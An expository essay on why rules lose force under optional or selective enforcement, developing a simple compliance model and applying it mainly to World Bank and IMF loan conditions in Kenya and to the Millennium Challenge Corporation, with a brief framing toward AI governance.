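# Why rules lose force when enforcement is optional or selective: lessons from foreign aid for AI governance

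## What it means for a rule to depend on enforcement

Enforcement means finding out whether someone broke a rule and penalising whoever did. Tax offices enforce tax law with audits and fines, lenders enforce loan terms by holding back money, and neighbours enforce local customs with gossip and cold looks. Political philosophers have long disputed how much rules owe their effect to enforcement and how much to people's willingness to obey, and economists, psychologists and legal scholars have since joined the debate. Governments have begun to pass laws on artificial intelligence (AI), and AI companies have published promises about safety, so it now matters in practice whether a written rule changes what a company does when nobody is required to act on a breach.

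People who say that rules are worthless without enforcement may mean one of two things. The strong claim is that no rule constrains anyone unless someone enforces it. The weaker claim is that rules lose force when they are burdensome to obey and the enforcer can choose whether, or against whom, to act.

Thomas Hobbes gave the strong claim its best-known wording in Part II of *Leviathan* (1651): "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". Hobbes thought that justice, modesty and mercy run against natural passions such as partiality, pride and revenge, so people keep their agreements only when they fear some visible power. Yet in the same passage he allowed that people keep the laws of nature when they have the will to and can do so safely, which leaves some room for obedience without enforcement.

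A rule is a general instruction about what certain people or organisations must, may or must not do. Its author may be a legislature, a lender or a company writing its own policy. A social norm is a shared expectation about conduct with no single author, which the members of a group uphold by approving and disapproving of one another. Monitoring is the part of enforcement that detects violations, through inspections, audits, reports and complaints. A sanction is the penalty then imposed on the violator, such as a fine, a withheld payment or a court order.

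Enforcement is optional when the enforcer can decline to act on a known violation with little consequence for itself. It is selective when the enforcer treats similar violations differently depending on who committed them. Optional enforcement makes selective enforcement easy, because an enforcer that can ignore any violation can ignore those of its friends. Either can also occur without the other. An overworked inspectorate that drops nine in ten complaints at random favours no one, while an inspectorate ordered to fine every foreign firm and no domestic firm is selective but has very little discretion.

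### The compliance condition

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of how sanctions affect decisions. He assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by spending the same time and resources elsewhere. If the offence brings in Y, the probability of conviction is p and the punishment is f, then the expected utility is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where U turns income into satisfaction. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion, white-collar crime and traffic violations as well as robbery and murder, so it is a fairly short step to extend it from individuals to companies and governments.

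Becker's expression reduces to a condition simple enough to apply to the cases of aid lending and AI law. If each unit of loss counts the same to the offender, the expression becomes Y − p × f. If g is what the party gains by breaking the rule instead of obeying it, and F is the sanction, the party obeys when g is less than p × F.

That condition leaves out every reason to obey except fear of punishment. Becker put the other reasons into one catch-all variable, which covers a person's willingness to commit an illegal act along with legal income and many other influences. Let n stand for a party's other reasons to obey, such as conscience, habit, respect for the law or concern for its good name, measured on the same scale as g. The party now obeys when g is less than n + p × F.

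The last change concerns p. Becker's probability runs from discovery to conviction in one step, and optional enforcement sits in the middle of that step, at the point where the enforcer knows of the violation and decides what to do. So let p be only the chance of detection, and let e be the chance that the enforcer then acts. A party complies when

g < n + p × e × F.

Both p and e are the party's own estimates of the probabilities. An enforcer with a reputation for strictness can therefore get more obedience, for a while, than it would if the party knew how often it actually enforces the rule.

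Suppose a firm gains 10 by breaking a rule and has no reason to obey except the fine (n = 0). The fine is 100, and inspectors detect half of all violations. If the enforcer fines every violation it knows about (e = 1), breaking the rule costs the firm 0.5 × 1 × 100 = 50 on average, so it obeys. If the enforcer fines only one known violation in ten (e = 0.1), the average cost drops to 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5 and breaking the rule pays, even though the rule, the fine and the number of inspectors are the same. Breaking the rule pays whenever e is below 0.2.

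If the enforcer acts on every known violation except those of one favoured firm, e is zero for that firm. Then p × e × F is also zero, however large the fine or the number of inspectors. Overall figures can hide the exemption. If ten firms, including the favoured one, commit the same violation and inspectors catch them all, the enforcer can report action in nine cases out of ten, which sounds strict. The exemption may also weaken the other nine firms' reasons to comply. Those that compete with the favoured firm lose business by obeying, which raises their g, and n falls for any that obeyed partly because everyone else had to.

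The condition treats p, e and F as interchangeable, so a fine ten times as large makes up for an enforcer who acts a tenth as often. Real offenders may not reason that way. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the probability of punishment affects the number of offences more than changing its severity. If they are right, the condition understates the harm that a low e does, and setting large fines is a poor substitute for regularly imposing them.

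Leaving a violation unpunished is not always a failure. Police and courts cost money, and the central question of Becker's essay is how many offences to permit and how many offenders to leave unpunished. In the example, an enforcer who acted on three in ten known violations would impose an average sanction of 15 and keep the firm obedient with less than a third of the work of acting on all of them. Discretion becomes a problem when it lowers the expected sanction below g − n for some or all parties.

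### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

A legislature sets the penalty, F, in advance, when it is easy to choose a harsh one. Someone else usually determines e, the chance that the penalty is imposed, after the violation. By then the harm is done, and punishing the violator means paying lawyers, quarreling with a powerful company, and perhaps damaging an industry or a borrower that the enforcer wants to see thrive.

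Suppose that fining the firm would do the enforcer 30 units of harm through trouble of this kind, and that dropping the matter would do 5 units of harm to its reputation. The enforcer will drop the matter, and a firm that foresees this will treat e as zero, however sincerely the enforcer announced the fine. A threat is credible only if whoever makes it would still want to carry it out after someone has broken the rule. Aid lenders have repeatedly had this problem. For example, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund paid Kenya after it had missed the conditions of its loans.

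Enforcement is optional when the enforcer loses little by doing nothing. Future dealings can increase that loss. An enforcer that expects to deal with the same firm again, or knows that other firms are watching, has a reason to accept the burden of enforcing the rule now to prevent later violations. That reason weakens if the enforcer can present each act of leniency as a special case.

### Obedience without fear

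The most serious objection to this account is that it starts from the wrong kind of person. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that sanctions are not what makes law binding. As the legal scholar Yasmin Dawood summarizes his position in The New Rambler's *Coercion and the Law* (2015), people can take an "internal point of view" towards rules, accepting them as guides to conduct and believing that they ought to follow them whether or not a sanction exists. *How to Explain Things with Force* (2016) describes Hart's example of this attitude, the "puzzled man", who asks about the law because he wants guidance on how to act. Hart contrasted him with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares only about what the courts will do to him. The firm in the worked example, with n at zero, is a bad man in this sense, but Hart's point is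 that many people are not.

In the late 1980s, the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed a random sample of people in Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding, drunk driving, illegal parking, littering and taking inexpensive items from shops. *Understanding the Force of Law* (Tyler, 2016) restates the results as regression weights, which measure how strongly each factor is associated with reported compliance when the others are held constant. Believing the act to be wrong had a weight of 0.33, and feeling an obligation to obey the law, which Tyler calls legitimacy, had a weight of 0.11. The expected disapproval of others (0.08) and the perceived risk of punishment (0.02) were not statistically significant. A national survey that Tyler and Jonathan Jackson analysed in 2014 gave the same ranking, with the risk of punishment at 0.00.

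Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher at the University of Virginia, took the other side in *The Force of Law* (2014), arguing that coercion, more than internalised obedience, distinguishes law from society's other rules. His reply to Tyler is that obeying the law differs from merely acting consistently with it. Someone who would never steal anyway doesn't show that the law against theft has any power. On this view, the proper test is whether people still do what the law requires when they face no threat of sanctions and have concluded that the forbidden act is, all things considered, the right or sensible one.

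Schauer acknowledged that few studies come near that test. In one that does, people judged a teacher who broke a rule requiring anonymous grading when following it would have produced an injustice. They favoured rule-following in the abstract but the better outcome in the concrete case. Dawood, in The New Rambler, doubts that we can learn much about law from a school rule, and mentions a companion study in which lawyers judged the same breach most harshly when the rule was mandatory, less harshly when it had an opt-out, and most leniently when it was only advisory. That is a small piece of evidence that n depends on how binding a rule appears, which is a problem for purely voluntary promises.

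Schauer also pointed to ordinary non-compliance. Without stringent sanctions, people often skip jury duty, ignore traffic citations, travel without paying and fail to license their pets. When nobody withholds tax on income and no third party reports it to the authorities, non-compliance runs at about 50 percent. Dawood finds this figure puzzling because tax evasion is a crime with serious penalties. A low expected sanction explains most of the puzzle. The penalty F is large, but the probability p of incurring it is small when no employer or bank reports the income, so the product can easily be less than the tax saved.

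Tyler answered Schauer with a rough version of the test. In the national survey, nearly everyone condemned shoplifting and false insurance claims, while fewer condemned speeding (72 percent) and littering (91 percent). Ignoring the sign, the correlation between perceived risk of punishment and behaviour was 0.16 for speeding and littering, against 0.07 for the other two offences. Legitimacy had about the same correlation with behaviour in both groups, 0.16 and 0.14. So sanctions matter more where conscience is weaker, and respect for the law matters in either case. Tyler also grants that coercion has more influence when the state puts enough resources into surveillance and punishment.

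The exchange seriously weakens the strong claim but leaves the weaker one largely intact. Tyler's surveys rely on self-reports and concern offences from which most people gain little. When g is small, a modest n is enough for people to comply. The surveys offer less guidance on a company that would have to delay a product or lose a market to obey. A company's n is also harder to determine than a citizen's, because it depends on its managers' consciences, its staff's views and what its customers notice.

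### Covenants and swords in the laboratory

Unlike surveys, experiments can add or remove sanctions. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested Hobbes's sentence in a series of experiments on common-pool resources, such as fisheries and forests, which are hard to fence off and which each user depletes for the rest. They tested agreements alone, sanctions alone, and an agreement followed by sanctions that the players themselves imposed.

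Eight players took part in each session. In every round, each player had either 10 or 25 tokens to divide between a safe market, which paid 5 cents a token, and a shared pool. If the group put X tokens in the pool, it paid out 23X − 0.25X² cents, split in proportion to each player's stake. The group earns the most when X = 36. A player who cares only about their own earnings will put in more, because the others bear most of the damage. If everyone reasons that way, each puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64. With 10 tokens apiece, each player then earns 66 cents a round, compared with 91 cents at X = 36.

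*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) gives the results for the wider series, including a later variant in which groups could vote to adopt their own system of fines. The percentages evidently count only what the pool adds to the safe return, so a group can score below zero.

| Treatment | Tokens per player | Share of maximum gain | Defection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 10 | 37% | – |
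| No talk, no fines | 25 | −3% | – |
| Talk before each round | 10 | close to 100% | 5% |
| Talk before each round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fines without talk | 25 | 39%, and no improvement after costs | – |
| One talk, then fines | 25 | 85%, or 69% after costs | – |
| Group adopted its own fines | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| Group declined to do so | 25 | 56% | 42% |

Talk alone worked far better than Hobbes would predict. Players decided in private and learned only the group's total, so nobody could identify or fine a cheat. Yet in the 10-token sessions they broke their agreement only 19 times in 368 opportunities. They did scold the unknown offender, which a Hobbesian could call a sanction, but it was mild and cost the offender no money. Bicchieri (2002) argues in *Covenants without Swords* that talking before a decision works because it calls up social norms, not because it makes people feel like a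 group. Under either explanation, the effect belongs in n. Talk worked less well with 25 tokens, when the temptation was greater and the defection rate more than doubled.

A player had to pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine someone else 10 to 80 cents, while everyone shared the benefit of better behaviour, so standard theory predicts that no one will ever pay. Players paid often, but less readily as the fee rose or the fine shrank, as one would expect of e when enforcement hurts the enforcer. A few players seem to have used the fines for blind revenge on those they suspected of having fined them. When players had made no prior agreement, the fees and fines cancelled out the whole gain from better behaviour.

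Groups that chose their own fines and their own limit on use got the best results, but only six groups had the opportunity and four took it. The two that declined may have been less cooperative to begin with, so the gap between 4 and 42 percent probably overstates how much the fines helped. Later experiments give even less support for punishment. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, Cason and Gangadharan (2016) found that punishment by fellow players did not raise cooperation, whether or not players could also make agreements, while the agreements worked well. In *Covenants before the swords* (2020), a history of sanctioning made groups whose members differed from one another less likely to reach an agreement afterwards.

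These experiments show that the strong claim does not always hold. They also expose a weakness in the compliance condition, which adds n to the expected sanction as though the two were independent. A sanction can reduce the goodwill it was meant to supplement, as happened when day-care centres began to fine parents for arriving late. The experiments involved a few players sitting face to face, with modest sums at stake. Those conditions favour cooperation, and most are absent between industry rivals or between a government and its foreign lenders.

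Outside the laboratory, Ostrom describes what happened when many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Local users' own rules lost their legal standing, and governments lacked the money and staff to monitor what they now owned. Forests and fisheries that legally belonged to the government were in practice open to anyone, and overuse often got worse. In terms of the condition, p fell to almost zero while the state was undermining n.

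Ostrom's account of trust helps explain why rules weaken gradually instead of failing all at once. Many people will keep an agreement as long as others do, and they watch for signs that others are complying. Sanctions on those who break it, whether by mistake or from temptation, reassure the rest that they are not being exploited. Each violation that everyone knows about and nobody punishes lowers both the compliance people expect from others and their own willingness to comply.

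In some legal systems, a law that has gone unenforced and widely ignored for long enough may lose its legal force under the doctrine of desuetude. Scots law applies this doctrine to statutes of the old Scottish parliament. English law does not accept it, so a forgotten English statute stays in force until Parliament repeals it, and a prosecutor may someday use it against a single defendant.

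## World Bank and IMF loans to Kenya: conditions missed, money paid

Foreign aid once paid mainly for investments such as roads and dams. From 1980 the World Bank, which lends to poorer countries for development, also made structural adjustment loans. These supported a government's general finances in return for economic policy changes. A borrower might promise to cut tariffs, lift price controls or sell state companies. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, set similar conditions on budget deficits, credit and exchange rates. Economists use the term "conditionality" for making aid depend on policy changes.

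The Bank and the government first negotiate the conditions of an adjustment loan. The Bank then approves the whole sum and pays a first instalment, called a tranche. Later, its staff review what the government has done. If they judge that it has met the conditions for the second tranche, the Bank pays that too. If not, the Bank can hold the money back, cancel it, or grant a waiver, which excuses the missed condition. In the compliance condition, the withheld tranche is the sanction F, the review determines p, and e is the chance that the Bank refuses to pay once it knows the government has missed a condition.

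In March 1980, Kenya became the first country in sub-Saharan Africa to take a World Bank adjustment loan. Higher oil prices, a slump in coffee earnings and the break-up of a regional common market had left it short of foreign currency. A case study for the Bank by O'Brien and Ryan (1999), in *Aid and Reform in Africa*, covers Kenya's dealings with lenders from then until 1998. The Bank made another adjustment loan, of US$130.9 million, in July 1982. Unhappy with the government's progress, it held back the second tranche, of US$50 million, for nine months. It released the money early in 1984, although the government had still not fully met the conditions, especially those on the grain market.

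### One grain reform in four loans

Maize is Kenya's staple food, and a state monopoly, the National Cereals and Produce Board, bought it from farmers at a high fixed price. The government subsidised the price in towns and covered the Board's losses. To protect the monopoly, it restricted private traders' movement of grain between districts. By 1987 the Board's accumulated debts equalled 5 percent of Kenya's gross domestic product.

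The system had powerful supporters. The Board paid large farmers promptly to keep their political support, while small farmers might wait months for their money or have to pay a bribe. Permits to move grain were profitable both for the people who granted them and for those who obtained them. Between the end of the Second World War and the 1980s, seven commissions of inquiry recommended a smaller role for the state, and no government followed the advice. So g, the gain from keeping the controls, was large long before the World Bank made their removal a condition.

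| Loan | Condition on grain | What the government did | What the Bank did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980, general | Free the grain market | Did not free it | Lent again in 1982 |
| 1982, general | Review maize marketing and implement the recommendations | Missed the deadline, later complied to the letter, then brought the controls back | Held US$50 million for nine months, paid on an assurance, and made no third loan of this type in the 1980s |
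| 1986, agricultural | Restructure the Board | Did not restructure it | Made a second agricultural loan |
| 1991, agricultural | Set yearly performance contracts for the Board and let traders move 44 bags without a permit, then 88, and so on | Allowed 44 bags in April 1991, withdrew permission in July, resumed in early 1992, cancelled in November 1992 | Cancelled the second tranche in December 1992 |

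Kenya promised to loosen state control of grain in four loans, according to O'Brien and Ryan's history. They quote the economist Paul Collier, who remarked in 1997 that Kenya had "sold the same agricultural reform to the World Bank four times", reversing it each time after the money arrived. Their history supports about half of his claim. Kenya never carried out the reform under the 1980 and 1986 loans, so it had nothing to reverse. Collier's description fits the 1982 loan well, but it fits the 1991 loan only in part, because the Bank withheld the second tranche.

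Some of the fault lay in how the Bank wrote the conditions. *Kenya* (Swamy 1994), another World Bank study, criticised the loans for carrying too many conditions and for asking for studies and action plans instead of results. The second agricultural loan made its second tranche depend partly on finishing two studies about fertiliser, a food security plan begun under the previous loan, and a drought plan. A government can finish a study without changing anything, and reviewers then have no violation to report, so a vague condition lowers p even when the reviewers are diligent. Swamy found that the Bank had released tranches when Kenya met conditions in letter but not in spirit.

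A long list of conditions has a similar effect on e. O'Brien and Ryan describe how hard it is to decide whether to release a tranche when a government has met most conditions and missed a few. The Bank once held a workshop with Kenyan officials solely to agree on a small set of meaningful conditions, but the officials saw the document that came back from Washington as another "Christmas Tree", their term for a loan with many conditions attached.

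Not every condition that Kenya missed was a good one. O'Brien and Ryan think the Bank was unwise to press for rapid import liberalisation in the early 1980s, when Kenya had large deficits and the IMF was pushing it to cut spending. Kenya also had an attempted coup within weeks of the 1982 loan. A lender with no discretion would have had to punish Kenya for not carrying out a policy that was perhaps unwise.

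### Why the lenders paid

By the time of the review, the Bank has already set the money aside for one country. Svensson (2006) explains why this matters in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*. Voters in rich countries cannot see whether a reform abroad has worked, but they can see how much their government gives, so the amount spent becomes the measure of success. Aid agencies usually decide first how much each country will get and only later whether to release it. Staff who refuse to release the money cannot normally use it elsewhere. A former chief economist of the Swedish aid agency, whom Svensson quotes, wrote that boards and parliamentary committees notice unspent money and may cut the next year's allocation. By the time anyone evaluates the results, most of the people responsible have moved to other posts.

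Svensson cites interviews and spending records from Sida, the Swedish aid agency. Many of its country departments paid out as much as 40 percent of their annual budget in the last two months of the budget cycle. Only 2 percent of the staff who answered said promotions depended on how a person's past projects had performed. Sida is much smaller than the World Bank, but Dollar and Svensson (2000) judged the incentives inside the two kinds of agency to be similar in many respects in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*

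Donors who care about the poor also face what economists call the Samaritan's dilemma. Refusing aid to punish a government hurts the people the aid would have helped, so these donors want to pay even after the government has broken its promise, and a government that knows this can break its promise safely. In Kenya, donors partly avoided the dilemma by treating different kinds of aid differently. When little or no adjustment money came in 1984 and again in 1992–93, they sent food and emergency relief because of severe droughts. This protected hungry people but also made up for some of the money the government had lost.

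Lenders also have to consider that a government that gets no new money may stop repaying its old loans. Kenya had always serviced its official debts until the 1990s, but it fell behind after donors froze their support in 1991, and by mid-1993 its arrears had reached about US$750 million. The Bank also gave countries with an active adjustment programme extra loans, called reflows, to offset their repayments on earlier Bank loans. For Kenya, these added US$348 million to the US$537 million of adjustment loans that the Bank approved between 1986 and 1991. Stopping an adjustment programme meant stopping the reflows too. O'Brien and Ryan do not attribute any particular payment to the worry about repayment, and they note that debt can also strengthen the lender's bargaining position, because a government that cannot pay its creditors badly needs a new agreement.

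A small model puts these reasons together, using invented figures in millions of dollars. A government has missed a condition, and the lender must decide whether to release a tranche of 50. If it refuses:

- the poor lose help worth 8 (H);
- staff suffer a loss of 6 from the unspent budget (B);
- expected repayments on older loans fall by 6 (D).

If the lender pays, it loses 5 in reputation (R), because borrowers will take its next conditions less seriously. It also gives up whatever good the money could have done elsewhere (V), but V is zero while the money can go only to this country. The lender refuses to pay when

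R + V > H + B + D.

Here the left side is 5 and the right side is 20, so the lender pays.

The government can work this out before it signs. Suppose that keeping the grain controls is worth 30 to it (g), its other reasons to reform are worth 5 (n), and the review always reveals a breach (p = 1). If the lender were certain to refuse payment, the government would reform, because 30 is less than 5 plus the 50 it would lose. It would reform if the chance of refusal (e) were anywhere above one half. But it expects e to be zero, so it signs the agreement, takes the first tranche and keeps the controls. Adding more conditions would not make the lender's threat to refuse credible.

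Delaying the money is usually a weak sanction. At an interest rate of 10 percent, waiting nine months for US$50 million costs a government about US$3.75 million. Even if a shortage of foreign currency made the delay several times as costly, that cost would not outweigh a g of 30.

Lenders did suffer a reputational loss in Kenya. O'Brien and Ryan conclude that lenders' willingness in the 1980s to waive conditions, or to accept partial compliance, "almost certainly" taught the government that it did not have to honour its commitments in full. The government either did not expect a freeze like the one in 1991 or thought that donors would lift it quickly. In a few cases, Kenyan officials accepted conditions they knew they would not meet. But the lender bears this loss over many years, while the official who releases a tranche has a budget to spend now, so in practice staff may treat R as close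 to zero.

### Two hundred programmes

Kenya's experience seems to fit a wider pattern. In *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, Svensson (2003) examined some 200 adjustment programmes and found no correlation between a government's record of reform and the share of the promised money it received during the period set for the reforms. On average, then, a government that kept its promises could expect about the same share as one that broke them, which makes p × e × F roughly zero for the current loan.

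Svensson later called this evidence preliminary. Reform is hard to measure, and random measurement errors would push any correlation towards zero. The comparison also leaves out later loans, and lenders may punish a government more readily at the next negotiation than in the middle of a loan. Kenya eventually received its US$50 million, but its poor record on grain was the main reason the Bank dropped plans for a third general loan in the mid-1980s.

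Zambia is an even clearer case than Kenya. In the 1980s the World Bank approved four adjustment loans to Zambia worth US$212 million and cancelled less than 2 percent of the money. The Bank's evaluation department, which reports to the board rather than to management, later judged three of the four programmes failures.

Dollar and Svensson, who use Zambia as an example, asked what distinguished successful programmes from failures. They began with 272 World Bank adjustment loans completed between 1980 and 1995, and measured success by whether the Bank's evaluation department judged that each reform had happened. Of the 182 loans with nearly complete data, 64 percent were successes.

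| Average for each group | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Government came to power by election | 50% | 32% |
| Government crises per year during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Loan size (US$ million) | 160 | 153 |
| Staff weeks of preparation | 141 | 128 |
| Staff weeks of supervision | 69 | 101 |

Domestic politics predicted whether a programme would succeed, but the lender's efforts did not. A newly elected government had an estimated 95 percent chance of carrying out its reforms, compared with about 65 percent for an authoritarian leader who had held power for 13 years. Political instability and high ethnic division lowered the chances. These political factors alone classified 75 percent of the programmes correctly, a modest improvement on predicting that every programme would succeed, which would have been right about 64 percent of the time.

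Programmes that received more supervision failed more often, but Dollar and Svensson suspected that this was because the Bank sent more staff to programmes that were already failing. To correct for this, they used facts such as the country's population and region, which influence how much staff time a loan gets but appear not to influence whether it succeeds. After the correction, neither preparation nor supervision had a statistically significant effect on success. The corrected estimates are imprecise, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

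Dollar and Svensson tested whether more conditions and more staff time made a difference. They could hardly have tested what happens when a lender refuses to pay, because almost all the loans were paid out in full. In the compliance condition, supervision raises p, but a higher p has almost no effect on compliance when e is close to zero. Dollar and Svensson also could not tell whether adjustment lending as a whole promotes reform, since every programme they studied had a loan.

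### When the lenders did stop paying

Lenders did sometimes enforce their conditions in Kenya, and the IMF was stricter than the World Bank in the early 1980s. It cancelled a 1979 credit arrangement after the government exceeded agreed limits on credit, and it ended the 1980 and 1982 arrangements before Kenya had drawn all the money. But each time it signed a new arrangement within the year, so the lasting penalty was small.

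In November 1991 Kenya's donors agreed to suspend adjustment money they had already promised and to promise no more until they saw substantial progress. The freeze held up more than US$400 million and lasted until mid-1993, or longer for some donors. Donors were responding partly to slow reform, but they were also angry about corruption and wanted multi-party elections, and with the Cold War over they had less reason to indulge an ally. The demands they were enforcing went well beyond the loans' written conditions.

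The political response came within weeks. In early December 1991 the ruling party and its parliament legalised opposition parties, which they had seemed firmly opposed to doing. O'Brien and Ryan credit donor pressure combined with protest at home. The economic response took about eighteen months, during which inflation climbed to an annual rate of 101 percent in the second quarter of 1993. The government then removed nearly all controls on foreign exchange within a year, and by 1994 it had ended all price controls. Lenders resumed payments, and Kenya eventually received about half of the frozen money.

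It is hard to credit this apparent success to enforcement alone, because the freeze and the crisis came together and their effects can't be neatly separated. Losing the aid worsened the shortage of foreign currency, which helped force the government to act. Swamy reports that by the spring of 1993 the strain had also led the government to reverse some of its earlier reforms.

Weak enforcement does not easily explain what happened with grain. President Daniel arap Moi reimposed the controls on moving maize in November 1992, a month before Kenya's first multi-party election in decades. Donors had by then frozen aid for a year, so it was clear that they were willing to withhold money. The government broke the rule even though enforcement was almost certain, which suggests that the controls were worth more to it then than the money at stake. The second tranche of the agricultural loan was only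 about US$33 million.

Reform went well in 1993–95, but it slowed again after lenders approved new programmes in 1996. This time they reacted sooner. The IMF suspended its programme in July 1997, when Kenya had drawn only a sixth of the money, and the Bank cancelled the second tranche of its loan in June 1998. Two years after the IMF's suspension, Kenya still had no new agreement. O'Brien and Ryan wrote in 1999 that borrowers could now expect lenders to demand full compliance, but saw no quick return to reform in Kenya. After each interruption of lending, the government took a long time to resume reform, if it did so at all.

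### Reforms that Kenyan officials wanted

Price decontrol went much better than grain reform. In the early 1980s the government still set the prices of almost all goods, under regulations dating from 1956. A small group of officials in the main economic ministries removed goods from price control year after year, usually through the finance minister's budget speech, and businesses supported the changes. The government liberalized trade in a similar way after 1988. In ten years the highest tariff fell from 170 to 25 percent and the average from 49 to 17 percent. Some measures went further than lenders had asked. Kenya opened a legal market in foreign exchange certificates in October 1991, when its relations with donors were at their worst, although the conditions of a Bank loan then in progress called only for better management of the licensing system.

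O'Brien and Ryan conclude that domestic politics and economics determine whether a government carries out a reform much more than donors' money does. Ryan was Economic Secretary to the Kenyan Treasury during the reforms of 1993–95, so this is partly a participant's account. Swamy sees a larger role for lenders, judging that the trade reforms would probably not have happened without steady Bank lending. All three agree that aid meant to pay for reform also helped the government put off reforming the civil service, which grew from 160,000 people in 1979 to 277,600 in 1989.

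The compliance condition can account for these differences. For price controls, n was high among the officials in charge, and they could act by decree within their own ministries. Grain reform needed the cooperation of a Board, a ministry and a president who all benefited from the controls. The lenders had willing partners in the Treasury for both reforms, but those partners lacked the power to carry out grain reform.

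Oliver Morrissey, an economist at the University of Nottingham, argues in *Recipient Governments' Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid Conditionality* (2002) that critics have judged conditionality by the wrong test. He says studies usually ask whether a government met every condition within the three to five years of an agreement. Almost any government fails that test, because reform is slow and politically costly everywhere. Governments look more compliant over five to ten years. Few African countries had fully freed their exchange rates by the end of the 1980s, as IMF programmes required, but by the mid-1990s most had something close to floating rates. Ghana, Mauritius and Uganda liberalised trade and kept to it, while Morrissey counts Kenya among the erratic reformers.

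He also distrusts the data on compliance. World Bank staff often judge compliance themselves and have an interest in reporting that all went well. A summary score gives a minor regulation the same weight as a major tax reform, or weights them arbitrarily. It also penalises a government for ignoring conditions that events have made foolish, such as ending food subsidies during a drought. These criticisms are fair, and they also apply to Svensson's 200 programmes.

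Morrissey's positive case is harder to establish. African policy did move in the direction donors wanted, but it might have done so anyway, because governments everywhere were opening their economies in those years. In his account, donors change policy by supplying information, training officials, helping to design reforms and paying some of their costs, not by imposing sanctions. All of these methods act on n or g. He agrees with the critics about enforcement. Once donors have committed money, he writes, everyone involved has an interest in paying it out, so the threat to withhold it is not credible.

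### Making borrowers compete

Svensson's remedy is for donors to promise one sum to a group of countries and divide it later, according to which governments have reformed more. A donor with 100 million dollars for two countries, for example, would promise the full amount to the pair instead of setting aside the usual 50 million for each.

This changes two numbers in the model of the lender's choice. Staff can spend the whole budget even if they refuse to pay one country, so B falls from 6 to zero. The money can now do some good elsewhere, so V rises, say from zero to 12. By refusing to pay, the lender now gains 5 + 12 = 17 and loses 8 + 6 = 14, so it refuses. The Samaritan's dilemma also becomes milder, because money withheld from poor people in one country reaches poor people in another.

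Competition would also help lenders judge excuses. President Moi justified the grain controls of November 1992 by citing the danger of drought, and a lender that looks only at Kenya cannot easily tell whether that was his real reason. If neighbouring countries suffer the same drought and leave their grain markets open, his justification looks much weaker.

Svensson anticipated several objections. Governments would find it harder to plan if their aid depended on what rival countries did. He replied that comparing countries hit by the same shocks should reduce that uncertainty, and that a donor could put only part of its aid into the contest. Borrowers might agree among themselves to do little and share the money, a possibility he left for further research. Managers in aid agencies would lose discretion and might resist. Morrissey's doubts about measurement matter more in a contest than in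 ordinary lending, because the donor must rank a tariff cut in one country against a privatisation in another.

### Paying only countries that already qualify

Dollar and Svensson instead concluded from their results that donors should look for governments that are already reforming and stop trying to turn other governments into reformers. The clearest attempt to do this is the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an aid agency that the US Congress established in 2004. A country has to perform before the MCC promises it anything, so the agency has less need to threaten it afterwards.

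The Congressional Research Service's *Millennium Challenge Corporation* (2026), a briefing for Congress, describes how the MCC selects countries for grants. Each year it scores poorer countries on 22 indicators of economic freedom, investment in people and just rule, using data from outside organisations. On most indicators, a country passes by scoring above the median for its income group, so countries partly compete with one another, as in Svensson's contest. To qualify, a country must pass at least 11 of the 22 indicators, reach a minimum score for personal freedom, and pass a test of either corruption control or government accountability. The board then chooses among the countries that qualify. Those it selects can negotiate a compact, a five-year grant usually worth between US$100 million and US$700 million.

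By September 2026 the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) had signed 50 compacts with 33 countries, worth over US$18 billion, though it has not carried all of them through. It can still withdraw support when a government's conduct deteriorates. Its *Programmatic Updates* record that it ended a compact with Niger because of a military coup.

Governments pay attention to the scores. Liberia's finance ministry has an MCC Eligibility Office, which held a four-day retreat in October 2026 on how to qualify for a compact, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026). allAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026) reported that the country passed the next month with 12 indicators, one more than it needed. This is evidence that the scores create an incentive, though a country can also rise above the median because other countries' scores have fallen.

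Morrissey objected to this way of selecting countries two years before the MCC existed. The main justification for it was a finding that aid promotes growth only where policies are already good. Other economists used much the same data but treated unusual cases differently, and they found that aid helped regardless of policy. If they are right, selecting countries this way withholds useful aid from poor people whose governments fail the test.

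In 2025, during the Trump administration's review of foreign aid, the MCC ended four of its eleven active compacts, in Timor-Leste, Malawi, Togo and Lesotho, and eight other programmes, including a smaller one in Kenya. It also added "America First" criteria for choosing countries. The Congressional Research Service points out that these criteria have no basis in the statute and that the agency has published no method for assessing them. Contrary to its past practice, the MCC also did not post its notices to Congress about the compacts it had ended.

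An arbitrary cut weakens a rule much as an undeserved payment does. A government's incentive to obey is the difference between what it gets for obeying and what it gets for disobeying. If a third of countries lose their grants whatever they do, the expected sanction for breaking the rules falls by a third, because a government that obeys can no longer count on the money. Governments cannot tell how much their own conduct mattered in 2025, and without published reasons they may assume that it mattered little.

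The agency has continued on a smaller scale. In December 2025 its board chose one country, Ecuador, to develop a new compact, according to the Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Report on the Selection of Eligible Countries for Fiscal Year 2026*. Congress cut the agency's annual funding from US$930 million to US$830 million for 2026 and took back a further US$661 million. Only one of the board's four private seats is filled, and that member is due to step down in December 2026. Unless Congress or the president acts, the board will then lack a quorum and be unable to select a country that qualifies or end a programme in one that breaks the rules.

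## Leniency for favoured states: IMF programmes in Africa and the euro area's deficit limit

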